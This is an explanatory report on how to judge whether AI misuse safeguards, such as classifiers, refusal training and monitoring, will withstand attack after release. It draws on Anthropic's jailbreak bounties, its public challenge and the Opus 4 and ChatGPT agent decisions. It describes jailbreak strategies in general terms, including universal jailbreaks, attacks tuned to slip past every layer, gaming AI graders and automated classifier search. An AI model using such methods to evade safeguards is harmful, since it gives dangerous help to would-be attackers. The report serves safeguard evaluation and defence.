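# What evidence should show that misuse safeguards will hold after an AI model is broadly released

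## Misuse safeguards and the decision to release

Misuse safeguards are technical measures that stop people from getting harmful help from an AI model. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer the public large language models, which write text and computer code on request. A model that can explain a laboratory method to a student or find a flaw in a company's software can also help someone make a weapon or break into a network. Developers therefore train their models to decline harmful requests. They also run classifiers, separate AI systems that block harmful requests and answers, and review usage afterwards to find abuse and act against the accounts behind it.

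These measures became much more important in 2025. AI Lab Watch's August 2025 post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes two ways to show that an AI system is safe. A company can show that the system lacks dangerous capabilities, or that it is safe despite having them. Until that spring, AI companies had said that their models lacked such capabilities. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their strongest models might have dangerous capabilities in biology, so the case for releasing them depended on the safeguards.

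Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The hard part is deciding what counts as "sufficiently" minimized and what evidence could show it.

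### One request, several layers

Suppose that a person with no training in chemistry asks a chatbot how to purify a restricted chemical.

Refusal training is the layer inside the model. The developer trains the model on many examples of requests it should decline, and it will normally refuse a plainly worded harmful question. But the examples are finite, and attackers look for wordings unlike any of them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports an automated test at Anthropic that used attacks kept out of the training data. A Claude model without classifiers refused only 14% of them. With classifiers, the refusal rate rose above 95%.

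The input classifier scores the request. To build one, Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution" of plain-language rules about permitted and restricted content, used an AI model to generate examples of both, and trained the classifier on the results. Their rules on chemical weapons permit high-school chemistry and restrict the purification of controlled chemicals, so the classifier should stop the request in this example even if the model would have answered it. It can miss a request that looks harmless by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that often became detectable only after the model had begun to respond.

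An output classifier covers part of that gap. It scores the answer token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word) as the model writes it, and cuts the answer off when the score passes a threshold. It can still miss an answer that is clearly harmful only when read with the request. Cunningham and colleagues also found attacks of this kind, and replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that scores the answer in the context of the request. Software faults can also let harmful text through. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer as harmful.

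Monitoring comes last and works across many conversations, so it can catch a user whose requests look innocent one at a time. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it announced that it was starting to keep all traffic on models of that capability for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that run over many requests. But monitoring cannot take back an answer the user already has, and someone who loses one account may open another.

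Developers stack these layers so that one catches what another misses, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. A developer who tests each layer separately and multiplies the miss rates will probably overstate the protection. Three layers that each miss one harmful request in ten would together miss one in a thousand if their failures were unrelated, but attackers try to make the failures coincide by keeping only the prompts that get through every layer.

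### Jailbreaks, and why breadth matters

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Jailbreaks range from tricks that yield one offensive sentence to methods that give access to a whole field of dangerous knowledge. Universal jailbreaks are at the serious end of this range. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has studied more than 30 advanced AI systems, compared a universal jailbreak in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) to a recipe that consistently gets harmful and accurate information out of a model, rather than a single toxic reply.

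Researchers define "universal jailbreak" differently. Sharma and colleagues define it as a technique that reliably bypasses safeguards on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and produces highly detailed answers. They tested for it with ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; Cunningham and colleagues used eight. The UK institute applies the term to attacks that work across a range of malicious requests to a given model. Whether testers report a universal jailbreak therefore depends on which questions they used and how detailed an answer had to be to count.

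Breadth matters because the worst harms take many steps. To make a chemical or biological weapon, a person has to obtain materials, process them, and fix whatever goes wrong. Sharma and colleagues argue that a model significantly helps a non-expert with such a project only if it is reliable, since a novice usually cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one, and only if it answers nearly all of the distinct questions in specific detail. If a technique for bypassing safeguards works on four questions in five, and a task has twenty steps that succeed or fail independently, it works for all twenty about 1% of the time. At 99 questions in 100, the figure is about 82%. Retries and knowledge from elsewhere help the attacker, so these numbers illustrate the effect of breadth and do not estimate risk.

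The argument is weaker where a single answer can cause the harm. In cybersecurity, an answer that reveals one serious, previously unknown flaw in widely used software may be enough. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks allows for this, since a narrow technique can be rated severe because of one output.

Whether a jailbreak is dangerous depends on the threat model, a description of who might misuse the AI model, for what purpose, and with what skill and resources. Tests designed around a lone amateur may be almost irrelevant to a state weapons programme, whose scientists can check answers themselves and may need help with only one difficult step.

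### Testing before release, attack afterwards

Developers gather most of their evidence about misuse safeguards over a few weeks or months, from at most a few thousand people, before they release the model to millions.

For Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting ways past the safeguards. SC Media reported that participants made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. The public can quickly match even this much testing. If a model has a million users and one in ten thousand of them spends ten hours a week trying to break its safeguards, together they spend 1,000 hours on it every week.

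A low success rate per attempt means little without knowing how many attempts an attacker can make. The *International AI Safety Report* found in November 2025 that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards around half of the time with ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, and at least one of a hundred attempts would almost certainly succeed. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and developers close accounts.

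Attackers also share what they find. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a public attack on the older system, while the newer one required a new attack that took more than seven hours. Once somebody publishes such an attack, other people can use it in minutes until the developer fixes the vulnerability.

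Safeguards can also change after release. In August 2026, about two months after launch, Anthropic retrained the classifier that guards Fable 5 against misuse in biology, so the test results from June described a classifier that was no longer in use. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* says that new methods of evasion also appear after release and more people try them. It proposes that developers keep measuring the risk during deployment as part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

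Release also lets the developer watch real attacks and respond to them. Anthropic's stated aim for Fable 5 was to make any remaining universal jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. On that view, release is partly a bet that the company can notice and repair holes faster than attackers can find and exploit them. Red teaming, in which testers make organised attempts to defeat safeguards before attackers do, shows how easily holes can be found but gives much less information about how quickly the company can repair them.

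### Beaten, at what cost, and with what result

A screenshot of a harmful answer posted on launch day and a developer's paper describing thousands of hours of failed attacks can both be accurate. Davies remarked that public evidence about jailbreaks points to different conclusions, and one reason is that people don't distinguish between whether anyone can beat a safeguard, how much effort that takes, and how much harm follows.

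Whether anyone can break a model's safeguards is the least informative question to ask about them, because the answer doesn't distinguish a careful developer from a careless one. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by late 2025, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes full robustness as probably impossible for any AI model.

Safeguards differ in how much effort it takes to break them, which a yes-or-no test of whether they can be broken doesn't show. Davies reported that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other harmful requests to the same model. Across providers, the time ranged from around 30 minutes to around five hours. He attributed the differences mainly to how much each company had invested in defences, since more capable models were only slightly harder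 to attack. Davies acknowledged that hours of expert time are a rough measure. A novice would presumably need longer.

Even when an attack gets a model to comply, harm may not follow, because the model may still give poor help. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. The variation worried them because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's ability less.

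Even an accurate answer may add little to what a search engine provides. Uplift is how much more harm a person can do with the model than with the other tools available. In one study by the UK institute, non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus, some with advanced AI models and some with the internet alone. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher in the AI group (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), which would raise a 20% success rate to about 54%. That is a large effect, although a person with a feasible protocol would still have to carry it out in a laboratory.

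### What each kind of evidence measures

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advise developers to state first what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind, and only then to collect evidence. The main kinds are these:

- Benchmark scores give the share of a fixed set of harmful requests, often combined with known jailbreaks, that obtain a harmful answer. They measure resistance to attacks that people already know.
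- Expert red teaming measures how long skilled attackers need to find something new.
- Bug bounties measure what a larger and more varied crowd finds for a given reward in a given time.
- Outside tests measure whether the developer's own findings hold up when people who do not work for the developer try to break the system.
- Usage data show what real users attempt after release, to the extent that monitoring catches it.

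Bug bounties and expert red teaming can give different results. On an intermediate version of Anthropic's classifiers, bounty participants found no jailbreak that drew out answers to every target question in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Expert red teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, though only with substantial effort and automated tools, as Cunningham and colleagues disclosed in a footnote. When a bounty finds no such jailbreak, that is evidence about what its participants can do, and the most capable attackers may not be among them.

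Usage data are the only evidence on the list that comes from actual misuse, but they arrive too late for the first release decision and can miss some misuse. After a researcher publicly shared a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had extracted genuinely dangerous content, according to SecurityWeek. That is somewhat reassuring, but an attack that gets past the classifiers might also get past such a review.

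### False positives

Evidence that a safeguard is robust means little without its false positive rate, the share of harmless requests it blocks or flags. A classifier that blocked every request would be impossible to jailbreak but useless. A stricter classifier threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones from students, doctors and security engineers.

After a broad release, even a low refusal rate affects many requests. The classifiers that Sharma and colleagues built for practical use raised refusals on ordinary Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and the later system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of traffic. On a hundred million requests, those rates would mean 380,000 additional refusals and 50,000 flagged requests, respectively. For Fable 5, Anthropic reported that safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) pointed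 out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on wrongful interruptions, not the false-positive rate.

At launch, Anthropic set its classifiers to block a wide margin of probably harmless requests as a precaution. Almost all biology questions were blocked and fell back to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the model's release by weeks or months. The August retraining cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, and Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content. Better training can thus reduce the tradeoff between strictness and usefulness somewhat, but each such change calls for a new round of attacks to check that the looser safeguards hold.

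### Models that their developers host

All of this assumes that the developer runs the model on its own computers and users reach it over the internet. Developers of open-weight models instead publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's classifiers or monitoring. The UK institute found that basic techniques also cheaply remove the trained refusals. The developer cannot patch a copy on someone else's machine. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found that developers of such models report few technical safeguards of any kind. The cases that follow therefore concern hosted models.

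Open-weight models still limit what hosted safeguards can achieve. The UK institute, citing external data from 2025, put the best open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If a dangerous capability appears first in a hosted model with strong safeguards, an open model with the same capability but without those safeguards may follow within a year. The institute argues that strong safeguards are still worth having because the delay gives governments and defenders time to prepare.

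## The public tests of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

In early February 2025 Anthropic announced that 183 people had spent thousands of hours attacking its new classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. The company then opened a model guarded by classifiers to the public for a week, and one team found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic published enough detail about both tests for outsiders to work out how much confidence to place in a safeguard when testers find no universal jailbreak.

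### How the classifiers work

The constitution behind the classifiers lists both forbidden content and permitted content from the same field. In Anthropic's example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas. Sharma and colleagues found the list of permitted content essential for keeping the classifiers from blocking too much.

The researchers generated most of the training data from these lists. A "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions without regard to harm, wrote questions covering every category and then both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filtered out accidental refusals. The researchers created more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones, and added ordinary harmless questions to reduce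 false positives.

Both classifiers are language models fine-tuned on this data. The input classifier reads the whole prompt. The output classifier's task is harder because at every token it must use only the part of the answer written so far to predict whether the finished answer will be harmful. Because the system cannot undo a decision to stop an answer, the researchers gradually shifted the training from scoring each position separately to scoring it by the highest probability of harm predicted up to that point.

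When a new threat appears, a developer can edit the lists, generate new data and retrain the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues used this flexibility to change what their classifiers covered, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in the human test to chemical weapons only in the later automated test.

### The closed bounty

Anthropic ran the first human test with HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with outside security researchers. About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405 based on their available time, experience and "demonstrated ethical judgment". Sharma and colleagues counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

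Over two months, the participants tried to make a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the technique got the model to answer, and paid $95,000 in total. It told participants how the system was built. For most of the programme, it told them which of their answers had passed and let them resubmit once.

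To grade participants' answers, the researchers had an unguarded model answer each question and turned its answers into a checklist of key information. An AI grader then counted how many checklist items the participant's answer contained. An answer passed if it got at least half the unguarded model's average score. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to produce passing answers to all ten questions.

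None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. Under a stricter criterion, which required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five, and the best participant succeeded on six across all their reports. The questions varied widely in difficulty. Only four reports succeeded on the hardest and more than 30 on the easiest, so a different choice of ten questions could have changed the result.

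Sharma and colleagues concluded that the most successful participants had mostly exploited weaknesses in the grader rather than defeated the classifiers. Many high-scoring answers were long and used the right technical terms but lacked the steps needed to cause harm. The nine broad reports may therefore be less serious than they look. But the researchers acknowledged that a grader that cannot reliably distinguish general knowledge from usable instructions can also score harmful answers too low.

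The number of hours is also an estimate, which the researchers inferred from usage logs calibrated with a survey of 69 participants. Their mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in Anthropic's announcement is a cautious figure based on the low end of that range, although participants may have overstated their hours in the survey.

The biggest limitation is that the participants attacked a system too restrictive to sell. Its designers had prioritized robustness, and it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

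### A usable version

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical system. They expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and used a smaller model for the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals, which was not statistically significant. The effect was more noticeable on chemistry questions. The classifiers increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

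In Anthropic's automated test, this version refused more than 95% of about 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts. No single way of altering a prompt worked for all ten target questions.

That is a good result, but most of the attacks combined techniques that the researchers already knew or could generate. At the time of the announcement, determined people had tested a version of the system that was too strict to use, and Anthropic had run automated tests on a usable version. It had less evidence about how well the usable version would withstand people with time to study it.

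### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to jailbreak a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers against chemical-weapons content. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question. On the third day, Anthropic began offering $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

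Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. Its chart shows 339 people passing the first level, so the count seems to leave out anyone who passed none. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants or teams did so on the sixth and seventh days.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, announced the first full pass on 9 February (The Decoder, 2025). He put the effort up to then at about 3,700 hours. Anthropic later gave the same figure for the whole event, so the first success came near the end of the recorded effort.

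Anthropic judged one of the four winning entries to be a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline, because the participant supplied parts of one answer and had to modify the technique substantially for some questions. The other two used several different jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

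Whether an attacker uses one technique or several matters less in practice than it did under the prize rules, because all four winners obtained detailed answers to all eight questions. A universal jailbreak is easier to pass on to a novice, but a skilled attacker working alone would presumably accept several narrower ones.

An AI grader again decided which answers passed. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and about 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic found that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of submissions. Anthropic also regraded the attempts of the two people who had stopped one level short. These errors probably didn't affect the main result.

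### The 2026 successor

Anthropic then tested an updated system, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of the classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). Cunningham and colleagues later disclosed results for what they call the last-generation system, which guarded the same model. Testers had found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The testers reported that these took an average of 27 hours to find.

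The researchers then tried three new designs. The first, a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request, was more robust but cost 50% more to run. The second used a small classifier to screen everything and a larger one to check only what the small one flagged. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because its flags lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

The final design replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the guarded model computes anyway while it writes, so the probe adds almost no computation. During a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the system then combined the two scores. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for the 2025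 version.

Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions. The table also lists the number of universal jailbreaks that bounty participants found, the computation used relative to the last-generation system, and the share of real traffic refused.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused |
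|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single combined classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier (final) | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost savings are large and easy to believe. The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but the drop is only about a third when compared with the last-generation system in the table.

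The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker than its ranking suggests. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, but they made far fewer attempts than against the last-generation system. If the final system were no better than that one, and successes came at random, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding at most one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, and about a one-in-three chance of finding no universal jailbreak. The final system did well on a separate set of recorded attacks, so it is probably an improvement, but the human tests alone cannot establish that. Experts broke the two-classifier system outside the bounty, even though the table also shows no universal jailbreaks for it.

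### What "none found" permits

In software testing, *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) defines residual risk as the probability that the next test input triggers a bug when testing has found none so far. The equivalent for the Constitutional Classifiers is the probability that the next hour of attack produces a universal jailbreak.

A simple calculation gives an upper limit on that chance. Suppose testers discover universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of *r* per hour, and each discovery is independent of the others. The probability that they find none in *N* hours is then e^(−*rN*), which falls below 5% once *rN* exceeds about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20). So if *N* hours pass without a discovery, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3/*N*.

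If 3,000 hours of testing produce no discovery, the upper limit on the discovery rate is one per 1,000 hours. If attackers then spend 10,000 hours on the model after release, the test result is compatible with about ten discoveries. In the earlier example of a model with a million users, attackers spend 1,000 hours a week, so they would reach 10,000 hours in ten weeks.

Using the mean estimate of 4,720 hours lowers the ceiling only to about six universal jailbreaks in 10,000 hours. Anthropic would have needed 30,000 hours of testing without finding one to lower the ceiling to one. The shorter test of the 2026 system gives a weaker guarantee than the closed bounty of 2025, since finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,736 hours allows up to 17 in 10,000. Finding none in the estimated 1,000 hours of the later bounty for Fable 5 would still allow up to 30.

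These are ceilings and not forecasts. The true rate could be far lower, and an empty test gives no way to tell.

As a rough check, the public demonstration had one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, or 0.27 per 1,000 hours, well under the ceiling of one per 1,000 from the closed bounty. A system with a rate of exactly 0.27 would get through a 3,000-hour test without a universal jailbreak about 44% of the time. Finding none in 3,000 hours is therefore statistically close to finding one in 3,700, even though the first sounds like success and the second like failure. The systems and questions differed, so the comparison can show only that the two results are compatible.

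### Why the ceiling may be wrong

The calculation treats every hour of testing as equal, and the demonstration gives reason to doubt that. No one had fully passed the challenge by the end of the fifth day. If participants spread their hours evenly over the week, they had spent about 2,640 hours by then, and the formula would have predicted an average of at most 1.2 full passes in the remaining time. There were four, and even at the highest rate the formula allowed, four or more would happen only about 3% of the time.

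This is partly because participants had to work through the levels in order, which made early success unlikely. They were also learning what the classifiers block, so someone who has spent four days testing them is more likely to get past them on the fifth.

The same problem arises in fuzzing, in which a program searches for bugs by feeding software large numbers of generated inputs. Some fuzzers use the results of earlier inputs to choose later ones. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme and Liyanage (2021) point out that the probability of such a fuzzer discovering a given error increases over time. They found that estimates ignoring this increase substantially understate the remaining risk. An engineer who trusts such an estimate may stop testing far too early, since the safe amount of testing can be orders of magnitude greater. Human attackers also learn from feedback,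 though they differ from fuzzers in other ways.

The number of testers and the time each one spends also matter. The closed bounty's mean estimate is about 26 hours per active participant, and the demonstration's total is about 11 hours per active participant. Yet testers needed an average of 27 hours to find each universal jailbreak of the last-generation system, and 100 hours to find the only one for the single combined classifier. Many participants in the 2025 tests probably stopped before putting in the time a successful attack would take. Their combined hours make a large total, but that total may be poor evidence of what a persistent expert would find in a second or third week.

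Data from ordinary software bug bounties support the idea that people are not interchangeable. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. They found that each researcher can expect to discover only a limited number of bugs in a given programme, but the total number found grows faster than the number of researchers. They attribute this to the somewhat different skills and habits that each newcomer brings. A broad release would likewise expose a model's safeguards to many newcomers.

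They also found that the rate of discovery in these programmes fell roughly in proportion to 1/*t*^0.4, where *t* is the time since launch. At ten months, for example, the rate would be about 40% of the rate at one month. If jailbreaks followed the same pattern, the constant-rate formula would overstate later discoveries. But the rate fell partly because researchers moved on to newer programmes where bugs were easier to find, and attackers who want one particular model's help have less reason to move on.

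Rules and prizes also influence what testers look for. The closed bounty paid in full for answers half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so participants had little reason to go further. Sharma and colleagues accept that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. The bounty paid about $20 per estimated hour, which is low for skilled security work. For the later tests, Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $35,000, paid extra for more detailed answers and shifted money from narrow attacks to broad ones. If testers find no successful attack under the new rules, that is better evidence than the same result under the old rules, even for the same number of hours.

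A tester might also find a universal jailbreak and not report it, either to sell it to someone who would pay more than Anthropic or to save it for a more capable model. For ordinary software, Maillart and colleagues recommended that bounty platforms reduce uncertainty over payment so that fewer researchers sell their findings on the black market. Anthropic's screening for ethical judgment makes concealment less likely in the closed bounty, but it also excludes the kind of people the safeguards are meant to stop.

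Participants competing for a prize also have reason not to share their methods with each other. After release, a method one person finds can spread to everyone, so the number of methods found per hour matters less than the time until the first one spreads.

Some conditions made the tests harder on the classifiers than real use would be. Anthropic notes that participants in the demonstration learned from the grader almost immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions in a laboratory to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could patch weaknesses and investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers.

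These are fair points, but they apply mostly to amateurs. A trained chemist can judge many answers by reading them. And an investigation helps only if monitoring notices the attacker before the attack works, which neither test tried to measure. The biases run in both directions, and the published results don't show that they cancel out. The 3/*N* ceiling would be reliable if testers drew attacks at random from a defined set and the developer made claims only about that set. When people choose their own attacks, the attacks aren't a random sample, so the formula is most useful as a check on optimism. It shows how little a test that found no successful attacks would prove even if the formula's assumptions held.

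### Automated attacks

In February 2026, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that an automated attack beat deployed classifiers that had withstood thousands of hours of human testing.

Hours of human testing don't show how much an automated attack could achieve. Testers of the 2026 system made about 114 attempts per hour. A program sending ten requests a second would match all 198,000 of their attempts in five and a half hours, and it could run many searches at once. Counting attempts instead of hours would not solve the problem, because a program may search in ways that no human tester would.

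A developer can still limit how many attempts an attacker makes before someone notices. The automated attack set off the classifiers many times during its search, and Davies and colleagues suggest that an effective defence must look for patterns across many interactions as well as judge each one. Evidence for such a defence would include how many flagged requests an attacker can send before losing access and how easily they can continue from a new account, neither of which was measured in the 2025 bounties.

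## Two release decisions of 2025: Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Three months after its public demonstration, Anthropic had to decide whether similar classifiers could protect a model it was about to sell. It released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections it had not used before. OpenAI faced a comparable decision in July over ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that browses websites, runs code and works through long tasks by itself. Both companies published their reasoning at length, but they did not publish a score that the safeguards as a whole had to reach. Neither was sure that its model was dangerous enough to need the new safeguards.

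### A threshold Anthropic could not rule out

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules the company wrote for itself, ties stronger protections to specific dangerous capabilities. The threshold that mattered for Opus 4, CBRN-3, concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, make or use such weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the stronger protections also apply when the company has not yet shown that a model is far enough below the threshold.

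Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections while it was still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold that requires them. It said it might return to weaker protections if it found that the model had not. It had ruled out only the need for the next level up, ASL-4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on weapons-related tests, and some outside red teamers said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

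Adding safeguards when a model's danger is uncertain is sensible, because tests for dangerous capabilities take longer to interpret as models approach a threshold. But this approach meant Anthropic had no measurement of how much danger the safeguards had to offset.

### The attacker Anthropic had in mind

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) focuses on a non-expert who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. After consulting biosecurity specialists, the company concluded that such a person would need a universal jailbreak that leaves the model's abilities largely intact. Anthropic calls such jailbreaks "highly effective universal jailbreaks" and built its case around making them rare.

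That choice left some threats out. The safeguards do not aim to stop people from extracting single, commonly available facts. Anthropic also provisionally excluded from its main analysis the case where a novice gets a complete plan from the model in a day or two and then carries it out without further help. It admitted that it had no confident view of how likely this was. The CBRN-3 threshold covers four kinds of weapon, but the classifiers on Opus 4 at first covered only biological ones.

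### What the standard demanded

The policy required safeguards that make Anthropic "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability, and it listed seven criteria.

| Criterion | What Anthropic had to show | Main evidence it offered |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | It has mapped the ways attackers could cause a catastrophe | Consultations with experts; the detailed threat models are secret |
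| Defence in depth | Each layer can catch what earlier ones miss | Refusal training, input and output classifiers, later monitoring, a bug bounty, and vendors who watch forums and black markets |
| Red teaming | Attackers with realistic resources are "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently | Human tests of earlier classifiers, automated tests of the new ones, and a bounty |
| Rapid remediation | It finds and repairs jailbreaks before they meaningfully add to the danger | An experiment in retraining classifiers on recorded attacks |
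| Monitoring | It has specified in advance what evidence would show that risk remains acceptable | A list of developments to watch, and a reassessment at least once a year |
| Trusted users | Vetted customers with fewer restrictions face equivalent controls | Manual vetting and continued monitoring |
| Third-party environments | The criteria also hold where a partner company hosts the model | A short public list of measures; the full documentation is secret |

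The policy deliberately set no number of red-teaming hours and no pass mark. A footnote explains that a principled pass mark would depend on things like how well the company monitors use and how fast it fixes jailbreaks.

Anthropic then had to define "robust." It argued that nobody can reliably quantify the risk of AI-assisted weapons, because no solid real-world statistics exist. It therefore read the standard as requiring "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm. When Anthropic wrote the commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and the company understood its task as changing that. It acknowledged that the standard could also be read to cover unlikely paths or demand perfect protection, but rejected both readings as disproportionate.

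This interpretation compares safeguards with the models of 2023, a very weak baseline, so a safeguard can count as a significant obstacle and still let a determined minority through. The red-teaming criterion seems stricter because it requires that attackers be "highly unlikely" to succeed, but the policy doesn't specify whether the four full passes in the public demonstration would be few enough.

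### The evidence for Opus 4

The evidence from human testers came mostly from the two 2025 tests described in the previous section. Anthropic reported that each of the four successful participants in the public demonstration spent at least an estimated 33 hours on it, and that the average was 50. Even after a jailbreak had worked on seven of the eight questions, the last question took at least three more hours of active work, so the jailbreak still needed adapting.

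But those participants attacked different classifiers, which guarded a different model against questions about chemical weapons, whereas Opus 4's classifiers covered biological weapons. Anthropic warned that the deployed system might be less robust than the old results implied, because its classifiers were smaller and had a lower target for false positives.

In automated tests, Anthropic applied known jailbreak methods to 25 harmful biology questions, and the new classifiers blocked 99.7% of the roughly 10,000 resulting examples. Anthropic also replayed successful attacks from an earlier bounty. An older system that had withstood thousands of hours of human testing blocked 93.1% of these, and the new one blocked 98.3%, which cut the misses by about three quarters. These results are good evidence that the release version was no weaker against old attacks, but the tests, like Anthropic's earlier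 automated ones, did not cover new attacks.

The bounty and other red teaming had also found several ways to get relevant information past the new classifiers. Anthropic reported that the answers were mostly much worse than an unguarded model's, "but this has varied", and that it had identified effective fixes.

Anthropic tested how much a jailbreak degrades the model's help by asking 24 people with technical backgrounds but no biology experience to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group of eight had only the internet, another had the model without safeguards, and the third had the model with safeguards plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than both of the others. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group, even though it had an extra day because of technical problems.

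So this jailbreak made the model much less useful. The finding that the jailbroken model gave no advantage over the internet is less certain, because a study with eight people in each group can reliably detect only very large differences, of roughly one and a half standard deviations. Anthropic cautioned against assuming that other jailbreaks would degrade the model's answers as much.

### OpenAI's precautionary "High"

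OpenAI also acted before it had proof. Its Preparedness Framework sets the "High" threshold in biology at meaningful help for novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the agent could provide such help. But its earlier models had been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that a series of small improvements could take a model past it without any one of them looking decisive.

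Outside experts gave OpenAI grounds for concern. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested ChatGPT agent on ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier o3 model. Seven other specialists thought the agent could greatly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

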